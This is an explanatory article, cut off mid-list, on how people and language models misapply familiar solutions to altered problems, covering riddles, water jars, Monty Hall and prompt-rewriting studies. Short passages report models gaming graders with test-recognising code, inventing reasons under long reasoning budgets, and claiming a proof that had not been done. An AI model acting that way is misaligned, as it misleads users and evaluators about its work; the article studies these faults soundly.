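# Heuristic shortcuts in language-model reasoning: treating an unfamiliar problem as a familiar one

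## How people and language models use old solutions on new problems

A language model is a neural network trained first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. It often treats a new problem as a familiar kind of problem and gives the usual solution for that kind. This works well much of the time, but sometimes the model gives an answer that would be correct only for a different question.

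A riddle that has circulated since the 1970s gives a simple example. A boy and his father are in a car accident, and at the hospital the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. People who assume that surgeons are men get stuck, because the surgeon is the boy's mother. Soffer, Sorin and colleagues tried a version that stated that the surgeon was the boy's father in *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning* (2025). Some models still answered that the surgeon must be the mother, according to Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system where two of the researchers work.

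The difficulty of the problem cannot explain this error, because the altered riddle contains its own answer and is easier than the original. The error raises the questions of when an old solution works on a new problem and why a model would use one that does not. A single riddle put to the models of 2025 is weak evidence of how often this happens, and researchers have since built larger tests. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), for example, uses thirty pairs of original and altered riddles. Psychologists have studied the same habit in people for most of a century.

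### Borrowing a solution

In *How to Solve It* (1945), a handbook for students and teachers, the mathematician George Pólya advised anyone stuck on a problem to look for a related one they had already solved and ask whether its result or method could help. He also told solvers to check that they had used all the data and the whole condition. A solver who answers "mother" has skipped this check.

Pólya wrote mainly about mathematics, where a related problem tends to look related. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, asked whether people could use a solution from a very different subject. They used the psychologist Karl Duncker's "radiation problem", in which a patient has a stomach tumour and surgery is impossible. High-intensity rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, while low-intensity rays would harm neither. The doctor has to destroy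 the tumour and spare the tissue. One good solution is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that their effects add up there. Only 2 of Duncker's 42 subjects found it, both after prompting.

Some of Gick and Holyoak's students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but they are mined so that small groups can pass and a large force would set off an explosion. The general divides his army into small groups and sends them down different roads to converge on the fortress at the same time. To use this story, a student has to picture both situations, match their parts (army to rays, fortress to tumour) and then apply the general's plan to the doctor's problem. When the experimenters told students to treat the story as a hint, all ten who had read it proposed the converging rays, compared with none of the ten who were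 given no story.

Students were much more likely to solve the radiation problem when told that a story might help. In a later experiment, students memorised the general's story and two irrelevant ones, believing this was a test of recall, and then tried the problem. Of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might help, 11 solved it. Of the 15 who were not told this, 3 solved it, and Gick and Holyoak suspected that only one of those had noticed the connection. Both groups remembered the story equally well. Without the two irrelevant stories, around 40% of students solved the problem unprompted, though with so few students the difference could be chance.

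These students had a fitting solution in memory, but most failed to use it because a fortress does not look like a tumour. The surgeon error is the opposite mistake: because the new problem looks just like the old one, the old solution is used even though it no longer fits.

Gick and Holyoak's students also made errors of that second sort. In another version of the story, the general digs a tunnel under the mines. The medical counterpart is to cut or push a way through to the tumour, which the second sentence of the radiation problem rules out. Eight of the ten students who read this version proposed it anyway, compared with 43% of the other students. (The count includes ideas that students later rejected, so it does not show how many believed in them.) In a third version, there is no enemy and there are no mines, and the general spreads his troops over the roads to put on a parade. The problem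 is quite different but the solution is the same, and 49% of readers still came up with the converging rays, compared with 76% for the attack story and 8% for no story. People can evidently take a solution from a story while matching very little of the problem it solved, and in this case the shortcut happened to be useful.

### The water jars

The psychologist Abraham Luchins (1942) showed how little practice it takes to make a method stick. His subjects had three jars of known capacity, with no markings on the sides, and had to measure out a target amount of water. In one training problem, which Greenberg, Reiner and Meiran (2012), in *Mind the Trap*, reused, jar A holds 21 units, jar B holds 127 and jar C holds 3, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice:

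127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

The same formula, B − A − 2C, solves all the training problems. The next problem, a test, has jars of 15, 39 and 3 and a target of 18. The formula still works (39 − 15 − 3 − 3 = 18), but so does 15 + 3. Most people who haven't practised the formula use the shorter method, while those who have just practised it tend to keep using it. Psychologists call it the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a setting or an attitude, when a practised method keeps people from seeing that another one is better or required.

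On the test problem above, the habitual formula still works, so using it only wastes a few seconds. DePaul University's *The water jar problem (Luchins, 1942)* includes a problem where the formula fails, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25. The formula gives 76 − 28 − 3 − 3 = 42, so the solver has to find 28 − 3 instead.

Luchins believed that practice beyond the first problem made no difference. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, checked this with 81 students, who solved 0 to 40 training problems before the test.

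| Training problems | Used the short method on both of the first two test problems | Solved the problem on which the formula fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

The 81 students were spread over six groups, so the individual figures are uncertain, but the trend is clear enough. One training problem was enough to make most students overlook the short method, but it took 20 or more before a sizeable share could not find the answer when they needed it.

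Laziness is a poor explanation for those failures. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* reviews think-aloud and eye-tracking studies in which people who were looking for another solution kept starting from the wrong element, and those who never found one kept their attention on the parts of the old solution. Expertise doesn't protect against the effect either. Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, describes chess studies in which one idea solved four puzzles in a row. Experts reused it on the fifth and missed a better move, which less experienced players found. Expert accountants also had more trouble than novices applying a new tax law that replaced one they knew.

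In related research on judgement, Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick (2002) proposed that people who face a hard question often answer an easier one instead, usually without noticing. They called this attribute substitution, meaning that someone sets out to judge one attribute of a thing but judges another that comes to mind more readily. In one of their examples, researchers asked students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had had in the past month. The two answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but the correlation rose to 0.66 when the dating question came first. Students who answered the dating question first had apparently judged their happiness with life by their love lives.

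The surgeon error seems closer to the water-jar error than to attribute substitution, although attribute substitution is a natural reading because Soffer and colleagues took their inspiration from Kahneman's later book on fast and slow thinking. The formula B − A − 2C is no easier than 15 + 3, but it comes to mind more readily. Similarly, "the mother" is no easier an answer than "the father", which the altered riddle supplies.

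### Where a language model's familiar problems come from

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first and longest stage of training, a program feeds it text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. The usual measure of error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. The error is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls. The program repeats this process over trillions of tokens from books, websites, forums and computer code.

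Famous problems appear often in the text used to train language models because textbooks reprint them, teachers post them with solutions and people retell them online, nearly always with the same answer. Developers filter out many exact copies, but retellings remain, so a well-known puzzle can still appear thousands of times, while an altered version may hardly appear at all.

Some invented numbers show what this does to training. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 copies of the surgeon riddle end in "mother", and one, with the altered text, ends in "father". A model that cannot tell which of the two words is coming has an average error of ln 2, or about 0.69. A model that recognises the riddle but ignores the altered detail can give "mother" a probability of 0.999 every time, and its average error is

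−(0.999 × ln 0.999 + 0.001 × ln 0.001) ≈ 0.008

Reading the detail correctly would reduce the error to zero. On this riddle, training rewards recognition about 85 times as strongly as it rewards careful reading. But models also learn from millions of other passages that make sense only to a reader who keeps track of who is whose father, and training on those passages rewards careful reading. The arithmetic doesn't show which effect is stronger on a given prompt, and Soffer and colleagues suggest only that patterns in the training data may contribute to the error.

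After this first stage, the model can continue any text but does not yet answer questions well. Developers then train it on examples of helpful answers and on ratings of the model's own answers. Many also add reinforcement learning (training by reward) on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics exercises with a known result or programs that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, a program checks the results, and the training makes the successful attempts more likely.

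A model's chain of thought is the text it writes between reading a problem and giving its answer. Writing helps because a model does only a limited amount of computation for each token. Each step it writes becomes part of the text from which it produces the next, so a long calculation can build on intermediate results. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now*, observe that DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, adjusts its strategy as it reasons. Such a model can therefore drop a method that does not fit, but it may not do so. Soffer and colleagues name ChatGPT-o1, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, among those with blind spots of this kind.

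The reward itself may be part of the reason. If the program checks only the final answer, and the usual method fits nearly every training problem, then applying the method at once earns as much reward as first checking whether it fits. Training is then rather like a very long run of Luchins's training problems. This is only an analogy, but it suggests adding problems on which the usual method fails. In Crooks and McNeil's experiment, 29% of students used the short method on both test problems before they met the one on which the formula fails, and 54% used it on both of two further problems afterward.

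### Templates and recasting

Two terms describe all of these cases. A template is a familiar type of problem together with its usual solution method. Recasting is treating a problem as an instance of a template, whether or not the template fits. The student who sees the tumour as a fortress recasts the radiation problem and solves it, while a model that answers "the mother" to the altered riddle recasts the riddle and gets it wrong.

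Recasting can involve more than repeating a memorised answer. The surgeon template contains little more than a stored reply, but the jar template contains a formula that works for capacities the solver has never seen. Templates are useful because they can apply to new cases like these. In *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition*, Aenugu (2026) credits the limits of human memory with pushing mathematicians towards ideas they can reuse.

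Recasting a problem does not always make it easier, either. Most people find questions about medical tests easier with counts ("8 of the 10 patients who have the disease test positive") than with probabilities. Yet *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* cites an experiment in which many participants who received counts converted them to probabilities and lost the advantage. Their method was harder but still valid, whereas the practised method fails on the jars of 28, 76 and 3. One line of subtraction is enough to show that failure, but few problems can be checked so quickly.

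## The difference between a sound reduction and a mistaken substitution

The jar formula B − A − 2C works only if its result equals the target. Every method relies on conditions that together guarantee its answer is right, and most are harder to see than this one. Using a method on a problem is a sound reduction if all of the method's conditions hold in that problem. If at least one fails, it is a mistaken substitution, because the solver has solved a different problem in which they do all hold.

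On the jar problem with a target of 18, the formula is a sound reduction, though a slow one. On the problem with a target of 25, it is a mistaken substitution because it gives 42. Tests of language models can blur this difference between wasteful and invalid methods. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) uses "unpuzzles", which are famous puzzles edited to have a trivial solution. According to the instructions for writing them, the edit should make the original solution "no longer necessary or even correct". A model that works through an unnecessary solution and reaches the right answer has only wasted effort. Ideally, the edited puzzle should also have a different answer from the original, which makes a substitution easier to spot.

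Whether a method fits is a fact about the problem. Whether the solver checked is a separate fact about the solver, so there are four cases:

| | The solver checked | The solver did not check |
|---|---|---|
| **The method fits** | The answer is right, and the solver has good reason to trust it | The answer is right, but the solver would have used the method even if it had not fitted |
| **The method does not fit** | The solver notices and can look for another method | The solver answers a different question without realising it |

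The students who thought of tunnelling through to the tumour and then rejected the idea belong in the bottom left. A model that answers "the mother" to the altered surgeon riddle seems to belong in the bottom right. Both cases in the top row produce the right answer. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the problem so that the method no longer fits and see whether the answer changes too.

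### The Monty Hall problem

A famous probability puzzle shows how much can depend on a condition that the problem never mentions. A contestant on a game show chooses one of three doors. One hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch to the last door. When the columnist Marilyn vos Savant wrote in 1990 that the contestant should switch, she received thousands of letters, and numerous mathematicians insisted that she was wrong. Most people think the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the car. In fact switching wins with probability 2/3, provided that four conditions hold:

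- The car is equally likely to be behind each door.
- The host is certain to open a door that the contestant did not choose and to show a goat.
- If both of the other doors hide goats, the host chooses between them at random.
- The host always offers the switch.

Fallis and Lewis point out in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that vos Savant's column doesn't state any of these assumptions in full. They think readers can reasonably make them, since people usually present puzzles without spelling everything out.

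Rosenthal (2008), in *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl*, gives a rule that solves the puzzle and its variants. If several possibilities start out equally likely and then something happens, their new probabilities are proportional to how likely that event was under each of them. (This is Bayes's theorem for the case of equal starting probabilities.) Suppose the contestant chooses door 1 and the host opens door 3 to show a goat. If the car is behind door 1, the host could have opened door 2 or door 3, so the chance of seeing this was 1/2. If the car is behind door 2, he had to open door 3, so the chance was 1. If the car is behind door 3, the chance was 0. Switching to door 2 therefore wins with probability

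1 ÷ (1/2 + 1 + 0) = 2/3

Now suppose that the host opens one of the other two doors at random and just happens to show a goat. If the car is behind door 2, he was as likely to open door 2 and reveal it as to open door 3. The chance of seeing a goat behind door 3 is now 1/2 whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2, and switching wins with probability

1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/2 + 0) = 1/2

Suppose the game is played 300 times. The contestant's first choice is right in about 100 games and wrong in about 200. If the host always shows a goat, switching wins all of those 200 games. If the host opens one of the other two doors at random, he reveals the car in about 100 of those 200 games. That leaves about 200 games in which he shows a goat, and switching wins only about 100 of them.

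In a third version, the host opens a door and offers the switch only when the contestant's first choice was right, so switching always loses. The table also includes Rosenthal's "Monty Crawl", in which a tired host opens the lowest-numbered door he can.

| What the host does | Chance of seeing a goat behind door 3 if the car is behind door 1, 2 or 3 | Chance that switching wins | Condition that fails |
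|---|---|---|---|
| Always shows a goat, choosing at random when he has a choice | 1/2, 1, 0 | 2/3 | None |
| Opens one of the other two doors at random | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | He is certain to show a goat |
| Opens a door and offers the switch only if the first choice was right | 1/2, 0, 0 | 0 | He always opens a door and offers the switch |
| Opens the lowest-numbered door that he can | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | He chooses at random between two goats |

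The last row shows that *K(m)* also depends on the question. If the tired host opens door 2 instead of door 3, switching wins with probability 1/2. He opens door 3 in a third of games and door 2 in the rest, so a contestant who always switches still wins 2/3 of the time (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2). The host's random choice between goats therefore matters for the question of how likely switching is to win after door 3 opens, but not for the question of whether to switch, because with this host switching is never worse than staying.

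Many people justify the classic Monty Hall answer by arguing that the first choice had a 1/3 chance of being right, that opening another door cannot change that, and that the last door therefore has the remaining 2/3. Rosenthal calls this argument "shaky" because it gives the right answer to the classic problem but the wrong one when the host opens a door by accident. Pynes, in *If Monty Hall Falls or Crawls*, objects that Rosenthal treats the wrong condition as crucial. He argues that Rosenthal's accidental version, in which the host slips on a banana peel and knocks a door open, is logically equivalent to the original. The dispute seems to depend on how Rosenthal worded the accident. Fallis and Lewis avoid it by stating that their host always picks at random between the two unchosen doors and might have revealed the car.

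Unstated conditions matter outside probability too. In the classic puzzle of the two guards, one always lies, the other always tells the truth, and a traveller may ask one question to find the right door. A standard solution is to ask either guard which door the other would recommend and take the opposite one. This works because there are only two possible answers, so a lie reveals the truth. *Two Agents, One Prompt, and Your Weight* (2025) poses a version in which the traveller wants to learn a number. A liar could then give any false number, which would not reveal the true one. ChatGPT at first did not identify how this differed from the original.

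### Related errors

Substitution is easy to confuse with verbatim memorisation, in which a model repeats a stored answer instead of applying a method. A simple alteration, which changes a problem but leaves the usual method valid, distinguishes the two. If the jars hold 20, 100 and 5 and the target is 70, a memorised "127 − 21 − 3 − 3" is wrong, but the formula behind it still works. Both fail on a hard alteration, a small change that makes the usual method invalid. The surgeon riddle has no numbers to change and a one-word answer, so a model that gets the altered version wrong may be repeating a memorised answer or misapplying a template.

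"Shortcut learning" is a broader term. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on new test data of the same kind, but fails on data that differ systematically. In the paper's simplest example, the researchers trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to go by position instead of shape, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance once the researchers broke the link between shape and position.

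A shortcut in this sense is a rule that covers many problems, whereas a substitution is one use of a method on one problem. "Switch whenever a puzzle looks like Monty Hall" is a shortcut that works on nearly every copy of the puzzle but fails on altered ones. Applying it is a sound reduction when it works and a mistaken substitution when it fails. A statistician who knows when the method applies but misreads a sentence can make the same substitution without having learned any shortcut. The two are also judged differently. Geirhos and colleagues judge a shortcut by comparing it with the solution people intended, which they concede depends on the observer. A substitution can be checked objectively, for example by calculating whether the odds change when the host opens doors at random.

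Distraction by irrelevant facts is nearly the reverse of substitution. A distracted model changes its answer because of a detail that should make no difference, such as the colour of the car, while a model that makes a substitution keeps its answer despite a detail that should change it. The two can occur together, because an irrelevant detail can also be a surface cue, a feature of wording or format that suggests a template without showing that it applies. For example, three doors and a goat can suggest the Monty Hall template regardless of what the host does.

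Overthinking means reasoning for longer than a problem needs, sometimes with a worse result. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from tests that asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place is south of another and then the reverse. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted itself slightly more often when it could write up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning than when it could write only 1,024. With the smaller limit, it declined to answer some of these questions for lack of information, but with the larger one it made up reasons to answer yes or no. A model can overthink like this without borrowing a method from another problem. It can also apply the wrong template in one line or over several pages.

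A model games a grader when it finds a way to earn marks without doing the task, such as writing a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected outputs. Its answer depends on how the grader works and usually gets the marks, whereas a mistaken substitution depends on what the problem looks like and usually loses them. Training that rewards only final answers could encourage both faults, so the same model may well show both.

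### Cases that test the definition

Under the definition, a right answer from an unchecked template counts as a sound reduction, and whether the solver checked the template is a separate question. Fallis and Lewis discuss a common procedure for updating probabilities, which is to rule out the possibilities that the evidence contradicts, then scale up the rest so that they add up to 1. The procedure relies on the evidence being equally likely under all the remaining possibilities. This isn't true in the classic Monty Hall problem, where the procedure gives the wrong answer of 1/2. It is true when the host opens a door at random, and 1/2 is then correct. Fallis and Lewis still call this bad reasoning, because the solver never found out whether the condition held.

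Experts often leave out steps, and Fallis and Lewis accept this when the intended audience can fill them in. They doubt that this excuses the quick argument for switching, because filling in its missing steps requires Bayes's theorem or something equivalent, and hardly anyone who accepts the argument has done this. The same doubt applies to a model that gives the right answer with an incomplete explanation.

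Asking the model to list the conditions would not be enough either. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined them correctly 94% of the time. When they then had to produce or edit examples of the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed about 40% of the time. These models are old, and newer ones may do much better, but the result shows that a model can state a rule correctly and still fail to apply it.

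Sometimes the condition a shortcut relies on holds only by accident. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave models puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. The models received the colours as numbers, and Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the numbers that appeared least often and taking the second smallest. This rule fitted all the examples and gave the right answer for the new grid, but only because the middle colour happened to have the right code number. It could fail if someone renumbered the colours.

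Beger and colleagues found that about 27% of the correct answers from OpenAI's o3 came with a rule that was either unintended in this way or simply wrong, compared with about 7% for people. The comparison is rough, because the people saw pictures instead of numbers and the researchers could not classify roughly a fifth of the people's rules. Melanie Mitchell, one of the researchers, said in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that people need right answers for the right reasons to trust these systems. The reason matters a great deal to anyone who wants to predict how the model will do on the next grid, though it matters less for a single answer that someone can verify independently.

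The distinction is harder to draw when a model notices the alteration but takes it for a misprint. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists "input distrust" among the ways reasoning models override conditions that a user has clearly stated. Suppose a version of the Monty Hall puzzle states that the host does not know where the car is, and the model replies that he presumably does and answers 2/3. For the problem as written, that answer is a substitution, even though the model noticed the change. If the user did make a mistake, however, 2/3 is the right answer to the problem they meant to ask.

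Readers of the original Monty Hall problem are right to add conditions that the text leaves out. The model, however, is contradicting a condition that the text states, which requires much stronger evidence of a misprint than a resemblance to a famous puzzle. The safest reply would answer the question as written and mention the possible mistake. If the model silently corrects the puzzle, the user cannot tell that it has answered a different one.

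The last case is a right answer that the model has guessed from a pattern. Arcuschin and colleagues gave models problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students. One problem asks for all positive whole numbers *n* for which some positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy

2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ

Claude 3.7 Sonnet found that *n* = 1 works. It then tried one set of values for *n* = 2, which failed, and claimed that "careful examination" showed no solutions for any *n* ≥ 2. The answer, *n* = 1, is correct, but one failed set of values does not rule out other values for *n* = 2, or any larger *n*.

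The missing proof is short. For *n* = 2, the equation can hold only if *a*, *b* and *c* are all divisible by 3. Dividing them all by 3 gives a smaller solution, whose numbers must also be divisible by 3. Repeating this would give smaller and smaller solutions without end, which is impossible because positive whole numbers can't keep decreasing forever. For *n* of 3 or more, the same argument works with 2 in place of 3.

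The conditions in *K(m)* must be ones that a solver could check without already knowing the answer, as one can check the jar formula with a line of subtraction. Otherwise, every lucky guess would be a sound reduction. The condition that no larger *n* works would justify the model's method, "try one case and generalise", and it holds, but *K(m)* can't include it because it is the answer itself. By this standard the model made a guess, and if the question asks for a proof, it has answered an easier question than the one posed.

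Arcuschin and colleagues do not call such guesses reward hacking (gaming a grader), partly because they found them both in models trained with reinforcement learning on checkable answers and in models trained without it. Memorised solutions cannot explain all of the guesses, since some appeared on the 2024 Putnam, which took place after the models' training data ended. When asked in a separate conversation to look for a gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged its own leap from one example to all larger *n* to be invalid, though it had not recognised this while solving the problem.

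## When recasting a problem gives the right answer

A sound reduction can be very simple. In one test problem, an airline has three steak dinners and three fish dinners for its crew of six and hands them out at random. The question is how likely it is that both pilots get fish. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model from OpenAI, began by recalling three problems about drawing coloured balls or marbles from a bag without putting them back. It then treated the dinners in the same way. The first pilot gets fish with probability 3/6, which leaves two fish among the five remaining dinners, so the answer is

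3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5

The method for balls relies on each remaining item being equally likely to come next and on no item going back into the pile. Both conditions hold for the dinners, so the method gives the right answer for them too.

### Telling a model to recall similar problems

GPT-3.5 recalled the bag problems because it was prompted to. *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced this technique as analogical prompting. The prompt turns Pólya's advice into an instruction to write out a few relevant problems with their solutions and then solve the new one. The user doesn't have to supply the examples because the model draws on what it learned in training.

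The benefit was modest. On MATH, a set of competition problems for secondary-school students, GPT-3.5 got 37.3% right with this prompt and 33.9% with one that only told it to think step by step. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the scores were 77.8% and 75.8%.

Recalling a similar problem can also mislead the model. Yasunaga and colleagues examined 50 of the wrong answers. In 28 of them, the model had recalled relevant problems and solved those correctly but failed on the new one. The researchers attributed 8 of these failures to relying too heavily on the recalled examples. In another 12, the new problem was too different from the examples, for instance because it was harder. Recalling one example also worked less well than recalling three, apparently because the model followed the single example too closely.

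It is unclear whether the examples helped because they were similar to the problem. In *Relevant or Random*, Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write irrelevant examples, such as questions about photosynthesis, instead of relevant ones. It got 75.3% right on GSM8K after irrelevant examples and 71.5% after relevant ones. On five other reasoning tasks, mostly in logic, relevant examples did slightly better on average.

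Many of the relevant mathematics examples had wrong solutions. In samples of 50, GPT-3.5 had correctly solved only 62% of the relevant problems, compared with 86% of the mathematics problems it had chosen at random. Qin and colleagues then replaced its solutions with ones from GPT-4, a stronger model. With these solutions, accuracy on MATH was 44.4% with relevant examples and 40.0% with random ones, but there was almost no difference on GSM8K. A similar problem therefore seems to help with harder questions, provided that the model has the right solution to it. However, this evidence comes from one old model, and today's reasoning models may recall related problems without being told to.

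### What models learn from worked examples

A model that recalls problems when asked may not use them when it solves a problem without being asked to recall any. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) instead examined which training documents had influenced a model's answers.

The researchers estimated how much each document influenced a model's answers. Measuring this directly would mean retraining the model without each document, which would take far too much computation for millions of documents. Their method approximates how each document shifted the model's parameters and how those shifts changed the probability of the model's answer. They applied it to 5 million documents and two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The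 reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or a simple equation.

For factual questions, the answer often appeared among the 500 most influential documents (for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one). For reasoning questions it almost never did, even when it appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. Many of the most influential documents for slope questions showed how to calculate a slope, in a formula or in code.

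This is good evidence that models can learn templates as well as store answers. It shows little about how models decide when a template applies, because Ruis and colleagues chose types of problem that the models already solved at least 80% of the time, and the usual method was valid for every type.

### Rewriting the problem first

Someone can also recast a problem before the model starts work on it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Task, Different Statement*, using eight models and 1,064 problems in mathematics, logic and programming. What they called a legal rewrite had to keep the problem's meaning, constraints, goal and set of correct answers, without giving away any part of the solution. The model that wrote the new versions never saw the answers. Software, a second model and human reviewers then checked the rewrites against these rules.

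A right answer to a legal rewrite is therefore also a right answer to the original. The model can still get the rewrite wrong by using a bad method. The researchers compared three kinds of rewrite. The table shows the changes in accuracy they reported for particular types of problem, averaged over the eight models.

| Kind of rewrite | What it does | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
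| Decomposition | Spells out the intermediate goals | Choosing among options +16.7; finding items that meet a condition +8.7 |
| Typed reformulation | Presents the problem as a different kind of task, such as planning or checking | Scheduling +33.6; choosing among options −23.6; finding items −24.6 |
| Concept reduction | Removes the story and, in its strongest form, restates the problem in symbols | Explaining a fact +33.7; judging a cause +23.2 |

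These figures overstate how well concept reduction works compared with decomposition, because the researchers counted the best of three concept-reduction rewrites for each problem but gave decomposition only one attempt.

The same kind of rewrite can help or hurt, as two examples with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, show. In a programming task, the model had to write code to add some items to a list. Its code altered the existing list, which failed the test. When the task was reworded as a question about what the list should look like afterwards, the model correctly returned a new list. In another problem, the model had to say how a typical person would judge the cause of an event at work. It got this right until a rewrite made the problem resemble an evaluation of workplace policy, and it then missed the detail that mattered. That rewrite had passed the checks even though it suggested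 the wrong template.

On the original wording, accuracy ranged from 42.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, to 63.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. (The paper's text gives the lowest score as 43.7%, but its results table lists 42.5% for Llama.) When the researchers counted a problem as solved if the model got either the original or any of its rewrites right, accuracy rose to between 80.0% and 86.4%, an average gain of 27.6 percentage points.

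That gain is much larger than anyone could get in practice, because it depends on knowing which answer is right. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. It gets half of them right. If it sees six versions of every question and needs only one right answer, its score becomes

1 − (1/2)⁶ = 63/64

or about 98%, although it still knows nothing. Real models don't answer at random, but on problems they find difficult, a change of wording can have a similar effect to a second toss.

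Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the gain came from extra attempts, though only for GPT-4o-mini.

| What GPT-4o-mini tried | Problems with at least one right answer |
|---|---|
| The original, once | 43.7% |
| The original, three times | 50.3% |
| The original, six times | 54.8% |
| The original and five free paraphrases | 60.3% |
| The original and a fixed set of legal rewrites | 76.0% |
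| The original and all the legal rewrites | 80.7% |

Free paraphrases raise the score by about 17 points, roughly half of the gain from the fixed set of rewrites. The other half, about 16 points, seems to come from how the legal rewrites restructure the problem. The rewriting model may have produced some of that gain by doing part of the solver's work, since finding the right intermediate goals is often a large part of solving a problem. Adding more rewrites raised the score from 76.0% to 80.7%.

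A fairer test is to choose the rewrite before seeing any answers. The researchers gave GPT-4o a summary of which kinds of rewrite had worked on which types of problem, and told it to leave a problem alone when in doubt. It chose to rewrite 199 of another 1,064 problems from the same sources, and accuracy on those 199 rose by an average of 11.0 points across the eight models. Without the summary, GPT-4o rewrote 208 problems and accuracy on them fell by 5.6 points. Choosing rewrites at random barely changed accuracy.

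Llama-3.1-8B improved by 31.2 points, which pulled the average gain up to 11.0. The other seven models gained about 8 points on average. Over all 1,064 problems, including the large majority that GPT-4o did not change, average accuracy rose only from 61.7% to 63.8%. The loss from blind rewriting is less certain, because the published figures conflict. The same table reports that Llama lost 6.7 points over the whole set but only 1.0 point on the fifth of the problems that changed, and both figures cannot be right. The averages for the whole set suggest that the true loss was larger than 5.6 points.

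GPT-4o could use the same three kinds of rewrite both times, but they helped only when it had some evidence about which kind suited which problem. That evidence may help less with problems from other sources, which the researchers did not test.

### Familiar problems in unfamiliar wording

If rewording a problem lets a model solve it, the model must already have had a suitable method but failed to apply it. Most of Gick and Holyoak's students similarly failed to apply the general's plan.

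Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Syntactic Blind Spots*, looked for such failures in five small models. They collected the questions each model got wrong and matched each one with a question of similar grammatical structure that the same model had answered correctly. A language model then rewrote the failed question to follow the structure of its match. One problem opened with Luke spending time at the beach and eventually noticing something about his sandcastles. The new version began with him building a sandcastle with four levels, each with half the area of the one below.

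All five models improved. The last column of the table, calculated from the published GSM8K scores, shows what share of each model's wrong answers became right.

| Model | Before rephrasing | After rephrasing | Wrong answers put right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-7B | 24.0% | 35.7% | 15% |
| Gemma-7B | 37.8% | 46.0% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3% | 59.7% | 22% |
| Llama-3 8B | 75.4% | 83.3% | 32% |
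| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.5% | 88.9% | 28% |

At least two-thirds of each model's wrong answers stayed wrong, so wording was not the main obstacle. The gains are also hard to interpret because the researchers rephrased only the questions that a model had got wrong, so its score could not fall. Even free paraphrases recovered some failures in the experiment with GPT-4o-mini, so a fairer test would apply both these rewrites and arbitrary ones to every question and compare the results. Someone checked that the rewrites kept the original meaning, but for only ten pairs.

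Williamson and colleagues offer a second piece of evidence. They scored each question for grammatical complexity, and on GSM8K the questions that models got wrong had higher scores. But the score includes a count of the nouns, names, numbers and verbs in the question, so a longer problem scores higher even if its grammar is simple, and longer problems often need more steps.

A more extreme test came in April 2026. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, took problems from the AIME, a demanding American competition for secondary-school students, and disguised them in 13 ways without changing the mathematics:

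- Three disguises change the vocabulary. They swap words for their opposites, wrap terms in invented notation or insert "not not" before numbers and adjectives.
- Three mix in a second problem, alternating with the first by line, by word or by character.
- Three reverse the order of the sentences, of the words or of the letters within each word.
- Four lay the text out as a picture: in a zigzag, around the edge of a rectangle, or winding back and forth along rows or columns.

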